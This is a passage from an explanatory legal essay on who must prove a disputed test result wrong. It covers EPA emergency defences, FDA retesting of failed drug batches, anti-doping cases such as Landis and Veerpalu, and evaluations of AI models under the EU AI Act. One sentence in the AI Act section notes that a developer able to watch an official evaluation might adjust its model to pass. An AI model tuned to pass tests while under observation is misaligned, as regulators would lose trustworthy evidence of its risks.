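The EPA took this reasoning further in 2015, when it told 35 states and the District of Columbia to revise provisions in their air-quality plans that protected plants during startups, shutdowns and malfunctions. In March 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled on that order, two to one and partly for each side (Environmental Law Reporter, *Environmental Committee of the Florida Electric Power Coordinating Group, Inc*, 2024). It vacated most of the order (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Delivers EPA a Loss on Startup, Shutdown, and Malfunction Waivers*, 2024). The court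 distinguished a complete defence, under which the company is not liable at all, from a rule that limits what a court can do once the company is liable. States could then choose whether to keep the defences that the ruling allowed (Sidley, *D.C. Circuit Largely Vacates EPA State Implementation Plan Call*, 2024).

In 2023, the EPA removed the emergency defence from the Title V rules. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in September 2025, in *SSM Litigation Group v. EPA*. The emergency defence was a complete defence, so it did not interfere with the courts' power over penalties. The EPA can therefore excuse a company entirely but cannot excuse it from the fine alone. This is slightly odd, but it follows from the Act, under which the agency writes the limits and the courts set the penalties.

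The EPA had also argued that the defence was an exemption. The D.C. Circuit had held in 2008 that the agency could not suspend its limits on hazardous pollutants during malfunctions, because the Act requires continuous limits. In 2025 the court rejected the EPA's argument, reasoning that a defence leaves the limit in force. The distinction affects the burden of proof. If the limit did not apply during a malfunction, a plaintiff might have to prove that the boiler had been running normally, whereas under an affirmative defence the company has to prove that there was an emergency.

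The EPA gave only legal reasons for removing the defence, so the ruling does not settle whether the agency could remove it for policy reasons. After the decision, Williams Mullen advised permit holders to watch how the EPA restored the defence to its rules and which states did the same.

An emergency would excuse only part of the boiler's 90 days. If a storm disabled the filters on day 50 and the company repaired them on day 53, the defence could cover days 50 to 52. The company would still be responsible for the old holes in the filters on the other 87 days.

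## When a drug maker may set aside a failed batch test

A drug maker usually still has the failed batch in its warehouse, and may have some of the solution that failed, so it can test again as often as it likes, whereas nobody can retest gas that has left a smokestack. Retesting makes it easier to expose a false failure but also easier to hide a real one.

Suppose a firm makes tablets that should each contain 100 milligrams of a drug, and the limits for a batch are 90% to 110% of that amount. The laboratory grinds up some tablets, measures the drug in the powder and reports 89.5%. This is an *out-of-specification result*, a result outside the limits set in the firm's drug application, an official reference work such as the United States Pharmacopeia, or the firm's own standards.

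The manufacturing rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require drug makers themselves to test each batch before selling it, investigate any result they cannot explain, and reject any batch that fails its specifications. Inspectors may not read the paperwork until much later, so the firm's burden of production in practice means having its evidence on file before the batch leaves the warehouse.

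A drug also counts as "adulterated" if the firm did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if the pills are fine. The government therefore only has to prove that the firm had no good reason to ignore the 89.5% result, not that the figure was right. Judge Gerry similarly treated unreliable wastewater measurements as a violation in their own right in *Elf Atochem*.

### One bad result or a bad batch

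FDA inspectors criticised testing at Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker, in 1989, 1991 and 1992. The government then asked a court to halt or recall many of the company's products. In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, Judge Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey granted much of the request in February 1993.

The FDA and Barr disagreed about what counted as a failure. The FDA held that any single result outside the limits failed the batch, unless the firm could invalidate that result. The government's expert said that even one bad tablet in a million tested would be enough. Barr said that a batch failed only when further tests had confirmed the first result.

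Judge Wolin called the government's approach extreme. The regulations require an "appropriate laboratory determination" before release, and he thought this left room for scientific judgment. The FDA's own inspector had conceded that a batch need not fail if scientific evidence showed the result to be an anomaly. The judge counted only production faults as batch failures, because the tablets themselves are bad if a worker leaves out some of the active ingredient or the approved mixing time is too short. A result caused by an analyst's arithmetic mistake is not evidence of the tablets' quality.

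He was no happier with Barr, which had defended investigations that consisted mainly of retesting. Before anyone retests, he held, the analyst must report the result to a supervisor, and the two of them must go through the notebook, the calculations and the instrument and write down what they find. What they find determines how much retesting is proper:

- If they find a laboratory mistake, a limited retest replaces the bad result.
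- If the fault lies in production, more testing cannot rescue the batch, because the first result was right.
- If they find nothing, the firm may retest, but it needs more tests than it would after a known mistake.

Judge Wolin accepted that firms would often end up in the last position, since the cause of an analyst's error can be hard to identify. For these cases, Barr had a fixed rule in its chemical tests that two more analysts would each retest the same sample. If both got passing results, Barr averaged all three results and released the batch if the average was within the limits. With a lower limit of 90, for example, Barr would have released a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91, because they average 90.3.

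Judge Wolin barred Barr from discarding a failing result on the basis of two passing retests. Barr's own statistician, Sanford Bolton, had testified that two were not enough. The judge also objected to using the same rule for every product, because a firm should consider the product's history and the batch's other test results. He declined to set a number of retests, but suggested in a footnote that three passes out of four or five out of six would not overcome a failure, and that seven out of eight might.

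### Why retesting needs a limit

Suppose a bad batch has a 20% chance of passing any one test, the tests are independent, and the firm releases the batch as soon as it passes once. After a first failure, the chance that the batch passes at least one of four retests is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. With ten retests, it is about 89%. A firm that keeps retesting until it gets a pass will eventually release nearly every bad batch, even if each test is as reliable as the first.

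Barr's rule was much stricter than that, because a bad batch would have had to pass twice in a row, which happens 4% of the time. But two passes still gave the firm weak grounds for confidence in a batch. The next table gives the chance that a batch is bad after one failure followed only by passes, assuming that 5% of the firm's batches are bad and that a sound batch passes 95% of the time.

| Passing retests after one failure | Bad batch passes 1 test in 5 | Bad batch passes 1 test in 2 |
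|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 34% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2% |
| 7 | Under 0.01% | 0.6% |

The chance that the batch was bad was 5% before any testing and is 3.6% after a failure and two passes. The three tests together have changed the estimate very little, so the firm would be releasing the batch mostly on the strength of its general record. The right-hand column is for a batch only just outside the limits, which passes about half the time. If a bad batch would be of that kind, the chance that this one is bad is still above 5% after the failure and two passes.

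Judge Wolin was right that two passes out of three are weak evidence that a batch is sound, but he did not explain it well when he said they gave only a "sixty-six percent chance" that the passing results were right. The share of tests that pass is not the probability that the batch is sound.

The table also flatters the retests, because real ones are seldom fully independent. Two analysts can share a bad reagent like Allegheny Ludlum's.

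### Twelve recalls out of fifteen

The government asked for the recall of 15 batches. Judge Wolin ordered the recall of 12 and refused the other three. His decisions on individual batches show what he would accept as proof.

The judge ordered Barr to recall a batch of hydrocodone tablets that had failed a strength test, passed two retests and gone on sale. He also ordered the recall of eight batches that Barr had released after taking new samples, because a passing result from a new sample did not explain the earlier failures. A firm may take a new sample if there is evidence that the old one was unrepresentative, but not on suspicion alone.

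Barr seemingly had better evidence for a batch of aspirin with codeine. In a test of ten tablets, one contained only 64.8% of the intended codeine, below the outer limit of 75%. Barr tested fifty more, and they all passed. The judge still ordered a recall. This test checks whether the drug is evenly spread among the tablets, and a poorly mixed batch would often yield fifty good tablets as well as a bad one, so the later passes did not contradict the failure. Retesting is far more useful when the laboratory has ground the tablets into a uniform powder, since every portion should then give the same result.

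Barr kept a batch of propylthiouracil, a thyroid drug, on the market because it had documented the analyst's suspected errors and then obtained passing results with the correct standards. It also kept a batch of hydroxyzine capsules that had several unrelated problems. One was a set of odd capsule weights. There was no evidence that an analyst's error had caused them, but Barr had investigated thoroughly and based its decision on all the data.

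The government had to show that it was likely to prove violations of the manufacturing rules and that there was a real danger of more. The judge would then presume harm to the public, so the government did not have to prove that any of these pills would have harmed a patient. He also presumed that Barr's testing methods were valid, because they came from the Pharmacopeia, federal regulations or applications the FDA had approved. But he still made Barr hand over the raw data from its studies of those methods so that the government could check them.

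According to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Ordered to Cease Distribution of 24 of 58 Products*, Barr had to stop distributing 24 of the 58 products it was then making and shipping. It could not resume until it had shown that its manufacturing processes were reliable. It could keep selling 15 others if it properly retested the existing batches. Barr later accepted a consent order and, the Pink Sheet reported, said that the case had "helped redefine the standards of good manufacturing practices" across the industry.

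### The investigation, step by step

The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* covers chemical tests. The agency issued this guidance in 2006 and revised it in 2022, partly to clarify its advice on outliers and averaging. The guidance is not binding, but the regulations it is based on are.

The investigation starts in the laboratory, if possible before anyone throws away the solutions. The supervisor goes over the method with the analyst and checks the raw data, calculations, instrument and chemicals. They can also test a suspected cause, for example by running the same solution through the instrument again if they think it briefly malfunctioned. A normal second reading would suggest that it had. Salisbury could have taken similar steps with its sludge, but a drug maker must take them whether or not it wants to contest the result.

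An analyst who spills part of a sample should record the spill at once and stop. The FDA does not want analysts to finish a test they already expect to throw out just to see the result. An analyst who did so could wait and mention the spill only if the batch failed.

A firm may invalidate a failed result only if someone has observed and documented an event during the test that can reasonably explain the failure, such as a wrongly diluted solution. Regulators and drug makers call this an *assignable cause*. A general feeling that the number looks odd isn't enough. Once the firm invalidates the result, the retest replaces it, but the firm must keep the original data. A firm can't blame laboratory error too often, because the FDA regards frequent errors as a sign of poor training, bad equipment or careless work.

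If the laboratory finds no error, the firm's *quality unit*, the department that approves or rejects batches, leads a full investigation. It reviews the production records and checks whether the problem has happened before. The firm must investigate even if it rejects the batch, because the same fault may have affected other batches. If an approved drug is already on the market, the firm must also tell the FDA about the failure within three working days, unless it has shown by then that the result was invalid.

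The full investigation may include retests of the original sample, often by a second analyst who is at least as experienced as the first. The firm must write down the maximum number of retests beforehand and can't change it in response to the results. If it reaches that number without satisfactory results, it must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. The FDA calls retesting until a result passes "testing into compliance".

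A plan fixed in advance lets an inspector calculate how often the firm's procedure would clear a bad batch, though it does not make any single test more accurate. Nobody can calculate that rate if the firm decides when to stop testing by looking at the results.

### Averages and outliers

Averaging can turn a failure into a pass without adding evidence that the batch is good. The FDA gives two examples with limits of 90% to 110%. In one, a batch tests at 89% and then at 90% and 91%. The average is 90%, which passes, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is very close to the limit. In the other, the results are 80%, 85% and 105%. They also average 90%, but results this scattered suggest that the test may be unreliable. In both cases the quality unit needs to see the individual figures.

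Averages are acceptable when the test method provides for them in advance. For example, a laboratory may take two or three readings of one solution and report their average as a single result if the readings are close enough together. Biological tests vary more, so the Pharmacopeia prefers averages for those.

Drug makers have also used *outlier tests*, statistical procedures that identify a value unusually far from the rest. Judge Wolin barred Barr from using them on chemical tests because the Pharmacopeia allowed them for biological tests and did not mention chemical ones. This argument is weak because he treated other gaps in the rules as matters for scientific judgment. The FDA reasons more convincingly that an outlier test can identify an extreme result but not its cause, which could be an uneven batch. Firms may therefore use the test to describe how far a chemical result is from the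 others, but not to invalidate the result.

### "Unknown laboratory error"

Firms still set failed tests aside without an assignable cause, according to recent warning letters, in which the FDA reports its inspectors' findings to companies and demands a response.

A contract laboratory in Provo, Utah, tested over-the-counter medicines for microbes. In at least five investigations, it attributed failing results to "unknown laboratory error" and relied on retests, according to FDA's *Rhyz Analytical Labs* (2025). The agency asked for an independent review of every failing result the laboratory had invalidated for American products over three years, to determine whether the evidence showed a laboratory error.

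A firm that blames a failed test on "unknown laboratory error" has found no error but still treats the failure as false. If a passing retest were enough to prove a mistake in the first test, any firm could prove a mistake by retesting until the batch passed.

FDA's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2026) describes a firm that blamed a low result on an error in preparing a solution, although its own laboratory check had found the preparation "satisfactory". The firm also left the original result out of its final report, so readers would not have known that a test had failed.

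A veterinary drug maker in Omaha, Nebraska, released a batch that had failed testing after averaging the results of three retests. The product first tested at 4.03, outside the limits. Retests of three bottles gave 4.49, 4.51 and 4.40, and the last of these also failed. The FDA noted in *ABS Corporation* (2026) that the firm's investigation had already traced the failure to workers skipping an adjustment required by the production instructions. The firm acknowledged that it should not have used combined results to override individual failures, and said it would stop accepting averages.

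### Sound batches that fail

A firm that destroyed every batch with an unexplained failure would destroy a lot of good medicine. Each batch goes through many tests, and the more tests there are, the more likely a good batch is to fail one by chance, just as a plant that runs monthly toxicity tests is more likely to fail one over time. Shortages of the drug also harm patients.

The FDA no longer takes the position it argued against Barr. Its guidance accepts that a first failing result does not necessarily mean the batch must be rejected, and gives an example of a batch a firm might release. The batch tests at 89.5% against a minimum of 90%. Seven retests of the original sample give results between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory finds no error, the production records show nothing unusual, the product has a good history, and the batch's other test results are consistent with the retests. The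 quality unit might reasonably conclude that the 89.5% result did not reflect the batch's true quality.

In this example, the firm keeps the 89.5% result in the record without invalidating it, and has to explain why the other evidence outweighs it. This is a sensible way to protect sound batches, because a firm that could release a batch only by finding a laboratory error would be tempted to invent one.

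The burden of persuasion is still on the firm. The FDA wants a full investigation to show that the failing result does not reflect the batch's quality, and it tells quality units to err on the side of caution. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the firm should not release the batch. Allegheny Ludlum would have won on evenly balanced evidence, but that court was deciding whether to punish the company for past discharges. A drug maker is deciding whether to give the tablets to patients, and if it wrongly rejects a batch, it usually loses only that batch.

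This example is easy, though, because the retests are tightly grouped and nearly nine percentage points above the limit. If they had fallen between 90.5% and 92%, all seven would still have passed, but the firm would have had much less reason to think the first result was wrong. The FDA does not say how many retests would be enough in that case, and a cautious firm would probably reject the batch, even though it might be sound.

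A firm can do a good deal to avoid that position. If its measurements typically vary by two percentage points, a batch whose true strength is 92% will read below 90% about one time in six, while a batch at 100% almost never will. The regulations already require firms to aim for at least 100% of the labelled amount, and the FDA advises caution over results that are low but within the limits. A firm that follows this advice will have fewer sound batches close enough to the limit to fail by chance.

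## How anti-doping rules divide the burden in stages

An athlete who thinks a positive test is wrong has much poorer access to the evidence than a company disputing its own figures. A drug maker tests its own batches, and even Salisbury had chosen the laboratory it later blamed. An athlete only provides urine or blood, while other people choose the laboratory, write its rules and keep its records. Doping is also a strict liability offence, so the test is often the only thing to dispute.

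The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the World Anti-Doping Code, which sports federations and national agencies apply. These bodies bring cases before a hearing panel, and international athletes can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS).

### Three questions in order

The anti-doping body has to prove the violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the panel, which bears in mind how serious the accusation is. This standard is higher than a balance of probability (more likely than not) and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. WADA's *Redline 2021 World Anti-Doping Code and 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, which marks the coming changes on the current text, likens it to the standard most countries use for professional misconduct.

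Panels must presume, in the anti-doping body's favour, that an accredited laboratory followed the International Standard for Laboratories, WADA's rulebook for analysing and handling samples. To resolve a dispute about the laboratory, they then work through up to three questions.

| Question | Who must prove it | How convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| Did the laboratory depart from the standard? | Athlete | More likely than not |
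| Could the departure have caused the positive result? | Athlete | It could "reasonably" have done so |
| Did it in fact leave the result unaffected? | Anti-doping body | Comfortable satisfaction |

Suppose the standard requires a technician to run clean urine through the instrument before each sample, to flush out traces of the last one. A cyclist says the technician skipped this step. If there is a 45% chance that the technician did, the cyclist loses at the first question, even if skipping the step would certainly explain the result. If there is a 60% chance that the technician skipped it, but only a 30% chance that this would explain the result, the cyclist gets past the first two questions. The anti-doping body then has to show that the mistake did not cause the result. A 70% chance that it did not is probably too low for comfortable satisfaction, though the Code gives no percentage.

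The first cyclist is banned despite a 45% chance that the failure was false. The second probably goes free, though that chance is only 18% (60% of 30%). This odd result comes from rules meant to make athletes find a specific fault instead of raising general doubts, and to give laboratories a reason to document every step. STABL lost because it could not show that its uncalibrated meters read too high. It might have done better under these rules, since a meter that can err in either direction could reasonably have caused a high reading.

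The third question has decided cases. In the American Arbitration Association's *AAA 2007 No. 30 190 00199 07 USADA vs Latasha Jenkins*, two accredited laboratories had found a banned steroid by-product in an American sprinter's sample. The panel set both results aside because the laboratories had broken the standard and the U.S. Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) could not prove that this had not affected the results. It reasoned that athletes must follow the rules exactly and are entitled to the same from laboratories. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2007_A_1332 Audunn Jónsson vs The International Powerlifting Federation (IPF)* (2007), the panel found that any departures from the rules on collecting a powerlifter's sample had not caused his positive result, and he received a two-year ban.

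The Code now applies a similar test to mistakes in collecting samples and in certain other steps. Breaches of unrelated rules, such as those on data protection, are no defence. Delegates approved the 2027 Code in Busan in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to World Bowls' *WADA publishes final versions of 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*. The new Code leaves the three questions unchanged but adds a comment that calling a breach "fundamental" does not help an athlete who cannot show that it could reasonably have caused the finding. Under another new comment, lie-detector results do not count as reliable scientific evidence.

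### The second sample

Collectors divide an athlete's urine or blood into an A sample and a B sample. If the A sample tests positive, the athlete can have the B sample analysed, and that analysis normally has to confirm the A result. An athlete who waives the B analysis can be found guilty on the A sample alone.

The number of retests is fixed in advance, as the FDA wants for drug batches. If each analysis wrongly fails 1% of clean samples, and the errors are independent, only one clean athlete in 10,000 fails both. But requiring two failures also produces more false passes. If each analysis catches 90% of doped samples, only 81% will fail both.

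But errors in the A and B tests are often not independent. Like any retest of the same material, the B test is subject to the same earlier contamination and any bias in the method. If the limit for a positive result is too low, both tests are affected.

The athlete is entitled to notice of the B sample's opening. If the anti-doping body fails to give it, the Code's test is again whether the failure could reasonably have caused the finding. The body can answer by showing that an independent witness watched the opening and analysis and saw nothing irregular.

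B sample results are sometimes inconclusive. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport case *TAS 2007/A/1444 UCI c/Iban Mayo & RFEC*, a Lausanne laboratory had confirmed EPO, a hormone that boosts red blood cells, in the A sample of Mayo, a Spanish cyclist. A Ghent laboratory then found the B sample inconclusive. After discussions between Mayo and the International Cycling Union, a Paris laboratory tested more of the B sample and found EPO. There was some reason to retest, because an inconclusive result is not a pass. But an anti-doping body that could repeat the analysis until it got a positive would have the same advantage as a drug maker that could retest until it got a pass.

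### Floyd Landis and two tests on one sample

The American cyclist Floyd Landis won the 2006 Tour de France. A French laboratory reported two signs of artificial testosterone in the urine he gave on 20 July, after the seventeenth stage. The first was a high ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related hormone that does not rise when someone takes testosterone. The second came from an isotope test, which measures the proportions of different forms of carbon. These proportions usually differ slightly between manufactured testosterone and the body's own.

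USADA treated the isotope test as conclusive and the ratio of two hormones as support for it, according to the charge quoted in the American Arbitration Association's *United States Anti-Doping Agency v. Floyd Landis* (2007). In September 2007 the panel rejected the charge based on the ratio because USADA had not established it as the laboratory standard required, according to the association's *AAA 2006 No. 30 190 00847 06 USADA vs Floyd Landis*. The dispute over the ratio was about how the laboratory had identified the two hormones. The panel upheld the isotope result and, by two votes to one, banned Landis for two years.

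Landis's lawyers had also attacked the isotope test over its quality controls, the manual processing and deletion of data, and the chain of custody. The majority considered these complaints separately, then considered whether the laboratory's errors had a cumulative effect.

The dissenting arbitrator, Campbell (2007), took a much broader view in *United States Anti-Doping Agency v. Floyd Landis*, writing that the laboratory had not been trustworthy "from the beginning" and had failed to follow the standard "at every stage of testing". Judge Gerry drew a similar inference about the earlier work of Pennwalt's laboratory in *Elf Atochem*. The inference is reasonable if the same carelessness could have affected both tests, but weaker if the mistake was specific to the ratio test, because the isotope test used a different instrument and measured something else.

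Landis appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The headnotes to *CAS 2007/A/1394 Floyd Landis v. USADA* (2008) start from the presumption in favour of accredited laboratories. This time the three arbitrators concluded that the laboratory "did not violate" the standard, as the Taipei Times (2008) reported. Because of that finding, the burden never shifted to USADA. Landis also had to pay $100,000 towards the agency's costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sports court upholds Landis’ doping charges* (2008).

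The appeal panel did not think that every laboratory error is a departure from the standard. In a legal note on the award, ANADO, an association of national anti-doping organisations, concluded that errors or bad practice will not necessarily rebut the presumption, and that an accusation of fraud needs substantial evidence. The wording of the standard is therefore very important, because an athlete who proves that the laboratory skipped a precaution may still have proved no departure if WADA's rulebook only recommends that precaution.

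### A good test with an unproven limit

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier, gave a blood sample in January 2011 that tested positive for human growth hormone. The International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years. In March 2013 the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) overturned the ban, although it accepted the test and found nothing wrong with the laboratory's work. *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* depended on the *decision limit*, the value above which a result counts as positive.

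Growth hormone is hard to test for because the body makes it too. The body releases it in about ten pulses a day, and its concentration in the blood can vary 500-fold, so a high level proves little. The test instead compares two groups of molecular forms of the hormone. Injected hormone comes in only one form, so it raises the proportion of that form. Each sample goes through two kits with different antibodies, and each kit has its own limit. All four of Veerpalu's results exceeded the limits, as required.

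| | Limit | A sample | B sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit 1 | 1.81 | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Kit 2 | 1.68 | 3.07 | 2.00 |

Veerpalu first blamed the handling of his blood. It had reached the laboratory in Cologne after 42.5 hours, and another 23 hours passed before anyone centrifuged it. The panel found no breach, because the 36-hour delivery limit in the guidelines was qualified by "preferably" and the laboratory standard had no firm rule on immediate centrifuging. Three experts also testified that any effect of the delay would be to lower the ratio, which would have helped him.

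The panel asked Veerpalu to show that a departure had more likely than not led to a false positive. That was a stricter test than the words "could reasonably have caused". A comment in the current Code says the athlete's burden on causation is lower than a balance of probability, so a panel should not apply the stricter test today.

The presumption in favour of accredited laboratories covered how the Cologne laboratory had run the test, but not the limits, because accreditation did not involve checking them. FIS therefore had to prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the limits were reliable.

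WADA wanted a limit that only one in 10,000 clean athletes would exceed by chance. It started with 300 samples, but many came from women or contained too little hormone to use. Results from athletes of African origin tended to be higher than those from white athletes, so WADA could not combine the two groups. It based the limits on the men of African origin because their higher results set limits that also protected other athletes. This left only 45 samples for Kit 1 and 48 for Kit 2.

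With 48 clean samples, the chance that even one lies above the true 99.99% point is about 0.5%, so WADA had to estimate that point by fitting a curve to its results and extrapolating. The estimate depends on the type of curve. Suppose a test gives clean athletes an average of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A lognormal curve and a gamma curve, two common choices for data of this kind, put the 95% point at 1.55 and 1.54, but they put the 99.99% point at about 2.85 and 2.51. An athlete with a reading of 2.7 would pass under the lognormal curve and fail under the gamma curve, and 48 samples would give little evidence of which curve was right.

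WADA used a lognormal curve for the first study. For two later studies, which it said confirmed the limits, it switched to a gamma curve because the lognormal one fitted badly. The panel accepted that the fit was bad, but the lognormal curve would apparently have given significantly higher limits with the new data. FIS's experts had earlier said WADA used the lognormal curve throughout. FIS disclosed the switch only in December 2012, six months after the hearing, in reply to the panel's second set of questions.

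The later studies had more data. By the time WADA published the limits in June 2010, it had 142 usable results from men for Kit 2, and the last study added 352. The panel said 352 results could sometimes be enough, but it did not trust them to confirm a limit that WADA had first set with a different curve. It was also unsure which results WADA had left out and why. Removing high results from suspected dopers makes sense, since leaving them in would raise the limit and let other dopers pass. But if a few of those athletes were clean, removing their results would set the limit too low.

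FIS pointed out that more than 10,000 tests had produced only 12 positives, and that four of those athletes had admitted using the hormone. These figures support the test more than the limit. At WADA's target rate, at most about one of the 12 would be a false positive. If the true rate were one in 3,000, about three could be. A limit can therefore be far from its target without anyone noticing in the totals, but the difference matters a lot to an athlete whose result is only just over the limit.

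Veerpalu's B sample gave 2.00 on Kit 2, 19% above the limit. The panel could not rule out that a properly set limit would have cleared him, so FIS had not proved its case and he won. The panel did not say that the limits were wrong, and it noted that many factors suggested he had taken the hormone.

### Who has to defend a limit now

The ruling did not end prosecutions based on the same test and limits, although FasterSkier, a skiing news site, wrote that it had effectively made them impossible. A year later, another CAS panel banned the cyclist Patrick Sinkewitz for eight years for a second violation, also involving growth hormone. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Cycling Doping hGH Eight Year Suspension Imposed on Patrick Sinkewitz*, his case was not borderline, and the Veerpalu award did not undermine the limits as such. This is sensible if his results were so high that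 they would have exceeded any plausible limit, because an uncertain limit is a good defence only for an athlete whose results are close to it.

WADA has since changed the rule as well. The ski federation's 2011 rules presumed only that accredited laboratories had done their work properly. The Code in force since 2021 also presumes that a method or decision limit is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after consulting the relevant scientists, or if it has been peer reviewed. An athlete who disputes this must notify WADA first, and WADA can then join the case or supply evidence. In a case before CAS, the panel must appoint a scientific expert if WADA asks for one.

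Veerpalu would probably lose under this rule on the same evidence. He would have to show that the limits were more likely invalid than valid, whereas the 2013 panel found only that the case for them was unconvincing. The panel also noted that nobody had shown the limits to be peer reviewed, but approval after consultation is now enough.

The right to join the case fixes a problem. FIS had to defend calculations that WADA had made, and CAS blamed WADA for the failure, according to a commentary on Mondaq. Making every federation prove the same limit in every case is also wasteful. For a similar reason, American courts hear challenges to a toxicity method when the EPA adopts it, though an athlete can still challenge a method in her own case.

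The presumption is harder to justify for a limit that only WADA can check. If WADA publishes its data, exclusions and calculations, other statisticians can find mistakes, and it is fair to expect an athlete to point to one. Otherwise, athletes have the most reason to examine the limit but must disprove it without the information they need. The Veerpalu panel recommended that future studies record each excluded sample and why it was excluded.

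For some substances, WADA tells laboratories not to report results below a *minimum reporting level*. Athletes cannot challenge where WADA sets that level or argue that the true concentration may have been below it. This is less unfair than it sounds, because having any amount of the substance in the sample is a violation. A decision limit for a natural hormone is different because it is used to distinguish doped athletes from clean ones.

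### Getting the laboratory's data

Athletes object that they must prove a departure using records they do not have. Veerpalu received a package of documents about his samples, which showed when they arrived in Cologne. But his experts could not get the test kits or all the data behind them, and the laboratory did not hand over its internal quality-control policy. He asked the panel to presume from this that the laboratory had broken the standard. The panel refused because no rule required the laboratory to share the policy.

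WADA had a decent reason to withhold the kits, since dopers could use them to practise beating the test. The panel accepted that independent experts and accredited laboratories had checked the method instead, and that a peer-reviewed journal had published its main elements. The reason for withholding the kits hardly applies to the statistics behind the limits, because knowing why WADA left out a sample does not help anyone hide growth hormone use.

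Accreditation and the B sample help against an incompetent laboratory or an isolated mistake, and defenders of the system say they protect athletes who cannot see everything. But neither would have revealed the problem with the limits, because accreditation did not cover the limits and the Cologne laboratory compared both samples with the same numbers. They also do little against a mistake that an accredited laboratory makes twice.

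Missing information hurt whichever side had the burden. Veerpalu had to prove a departure, so he lost the quality-control argument when he could not see the policy. FIS had to prove the limits, so it lost when its explanations were incomplete. Since WADA's change, panels presume the limits are valid, so the same gaps would now count against the athlete. Access to data therefore matters more than it did in 2013.

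The Landis case offers a better model. The first panel ordered USADA to produce certain laboratory documents and appointed its own expert to supervise the extraction of the electronic data files, so that the parties could re-run the results. An expert who answers to the panel can examine sensitive material without passing it to dopers. But this took two days of preliminary hearings and a well-funded defence, which most athletes could not afford. In Veerpalu's case, the panel found his lawyers' submissions unclear and uncovered the switch between curves through its own questions, without which it might have upheld the ban.

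Two changes to the Code would help. Athletes could have the same right as WADA to insist on an expert, and panels could draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose data, as the Code already allows when an athlete refuses to answer questions at a hearing.

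## What AI law says about a disputed official evaluation

The anti-doping rules specify who must prove a laboratory error and how convincingly, but the European Union's AI Act has no equivalent. The Act lets officials test AI models and fine the companies that build them, but it doesn't say who bears the burden of proof when a company argues that the test was wrong. The best guide to that question is a 2012 judgment in a case about a sticker on an office door in Munich.

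### What the Commission can do with a test

Official tests under these rules apply to *general-purpose AI models*, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm across the EU. These developers must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties, mainly through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

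The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the main powers in *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on measures and *Article 101* on fines. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying, but only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, for instance after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts.

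If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Commission may request that the developer reduce the risk. Where necessary and appropriate, it may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules on general-purpose models, supplied false or incomplete information, ignored a requested measure, or refused access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

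The Act does not list a bad test result as a ground for a fine. Unlike a permit with a zinc limit, it sets no score that an AI model must achieve. To fine a developer over a bad result, the Commission has to connect the result to a duty, for example by arguing that a developer who had assessed the risk properly would have found and fixed the problem.

This gives a developer more arguments than a plant with a zinc limit has. The developer can argue that the result was wrong, or that the result was right but the developer had done everything the Act requires. The second argument would not have helped Union Oil, because liability for a discharge is strict.

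### The rules for testing and replying

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Commission can demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and to everything else the developer's own employees can reach. Its decision must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline for access, and may set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not spoil the test. The developer must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

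The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. This is reasonable, because a developer that could watch the test might adjust the model to pass it. But the developer may then have no record of its own. A drug maker can look up what its analyst did with a failed sample, whereas a developer without logs depends on the Commission's records, much as Veerpalu depended on the Cologne laboratory's.

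The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the test. When it checks their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer that thinks an expert fails the Act's criteria can submit reasoned observations. The Commission may then end the appointment if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria. Even if the developer meets this very demanding standard, the Commission does not have to remove the expert, and the Regulation has no rule on what happens to a test the expert has already run.

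Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit evidence. The reply can be up to 50 pages, excluding annexes that serve only as evidence, so the logs of a second test would not count toward the limit. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, though it can extend the deadline if the developer asks in time and gives reasons.

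Three weeks is a short time to investigate a complicated evaluation, and the developer cannot see the Commission's file until the preliminary findings arrive. It then receives every document the findings mention, with confidential passages blacked out. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the developer hires and names in advance, can normally see the whole unredacted file, but they cannot show it to the developer's staff.

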